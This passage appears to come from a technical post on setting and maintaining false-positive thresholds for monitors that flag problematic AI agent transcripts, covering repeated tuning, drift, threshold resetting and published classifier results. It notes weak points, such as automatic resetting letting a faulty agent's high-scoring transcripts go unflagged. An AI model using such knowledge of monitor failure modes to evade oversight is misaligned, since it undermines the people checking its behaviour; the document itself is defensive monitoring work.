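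Repeated tuning on the same sample also weakens the guarantee. Suppose an operator tries 20 prompts, sets a threshold for each with 95% confidence and keeps the one that catches the most bad transcripts. If the failures are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one threshold is too low. The operator is more likely to keep such a threshold, because a lower threshold catches more bad transcripts. One solution is to divide the allowed 5% chance of failure by 20, which raises the number of benign transcripts needed for an FPR of 0.1% from 2,995 to 5,989. Another is to choose the prompt on one sample and set the threshold on a new one.

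### Watching for drift

Even a correctly chosen threshold goes out of date when the traffic changes. *Sequential Score Adaptation with Extreme Value Theory for Robust Railway Track Inspection* (2015) describes this problem for cameras used to detect damaged track, where a fixed threshold's false-alarm rate varies widely as the light and viewing angle change. A new version of the agent or a new group of customers could have the same effect on a monitor.

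The flag rate is the simplest thing to monitor. At a million transcripts a day and an FPR of 0.1%, a 10% rise from 1,000 false alarms to 1,100 is noticeable within a day. At an FPR of 0.005%, the operator expects 50 false alarms a day, give or take seven, and even a 20% rise takes about five days to become noticeable.

More flags can mean more misconduct or more false alarms, and reviewers' verdicts show which. If the flag rate rises but rescoring a fixed set of old transcripts gives the same scores as before, the traffic must have changed rather than the monitor. Tracking a lower quantile, such as the score that 1% of transcripts exceed, gives earlier warning because more transcripts score above it, but it can miss a shift confined to the very highest scores.

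The operator resets the threshold by collecting a new benign sample and repeating the procedure. Pasche and colleagues describe a compromise that keeps older data but gives more weight to the cases most like the current ones. In their test on the river Aare in Switzerland, these were days from the same season. An operator could give more weight to recent transcripts, or to those from the same point in a monthly cycle. But weighting can't make data from a different regime usable. Pasche and colleagues left out all river measurements after 1999 because the distribution had changed too much.

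Fully automatic resetting is risky. If a faulty agent begins to produce 0.2% of all traffic and its transcripts score highly, software that keeps the flag rate at 0.1% will raise the threshold until about half of them are no longer flagged. Reviewers therefore need to check the highest scores in each new sample. Frequent resetting also makes it more likely that an unlucky sample will produce a threshold that is too low. With twelve independent resets a year, each at 95% confidence, there is a 46% chance that at least one threshold has a false-positive rate above its target.

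### Published results at low false-positive rates

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compare classifiers that detect requests for information about biological weapons. They plot the true-positive rate on a test set at false-positive rates (FPRs) from 0.1% to 10%, but they do not give the threshold or FPR of a classifier in use. The test set contains many harmless requests that look harmful, so they expect a higher FPR on it than on typical traffic.

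They found the TPR at any single FPR too noisy for comparing classifiers, so they used the area under the ROC curve with FPR on a logarithmic axis. This gives the range from 0.1% to 1% the same weight as the range from 1% to 10%. The metric works for comparing designs, but an operator still needs the TPR at the FPR they intend to use.

Several of the classifiers started from pretrained models. Each request was followed by "The dialog was", and the models were trained to continue with "harmful" or "not". This is the label-token method, but the models labelled "base" had been trained for the task on about 70,000 examples. Cunningham and colleagues prompted only one model without such training, and it was post-trained, so their results don't show how a prompted base model would perform.

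One of their findings does bear on calibration. Classifiers made by retraining only the last layers of a large model did as well on the test as fully trained smaller classifiers, despite having a much higher loss on data like the training set. A lower loss means a better fit to familiar data, but it did not reliably mean better detection on unfamiliar data at low FPRs.

Chegini and colleagues list Llama-3-1B and Llama-3-8B without the "Instruct" suffix they give the Qwen2.5 models, so they may have tested prompted base models at an FPR of 1%. Even if they did, the results don't include post-trained versions of the same two models, so we can't tell from them whether base or post-trained models detect more at a strict threshold.
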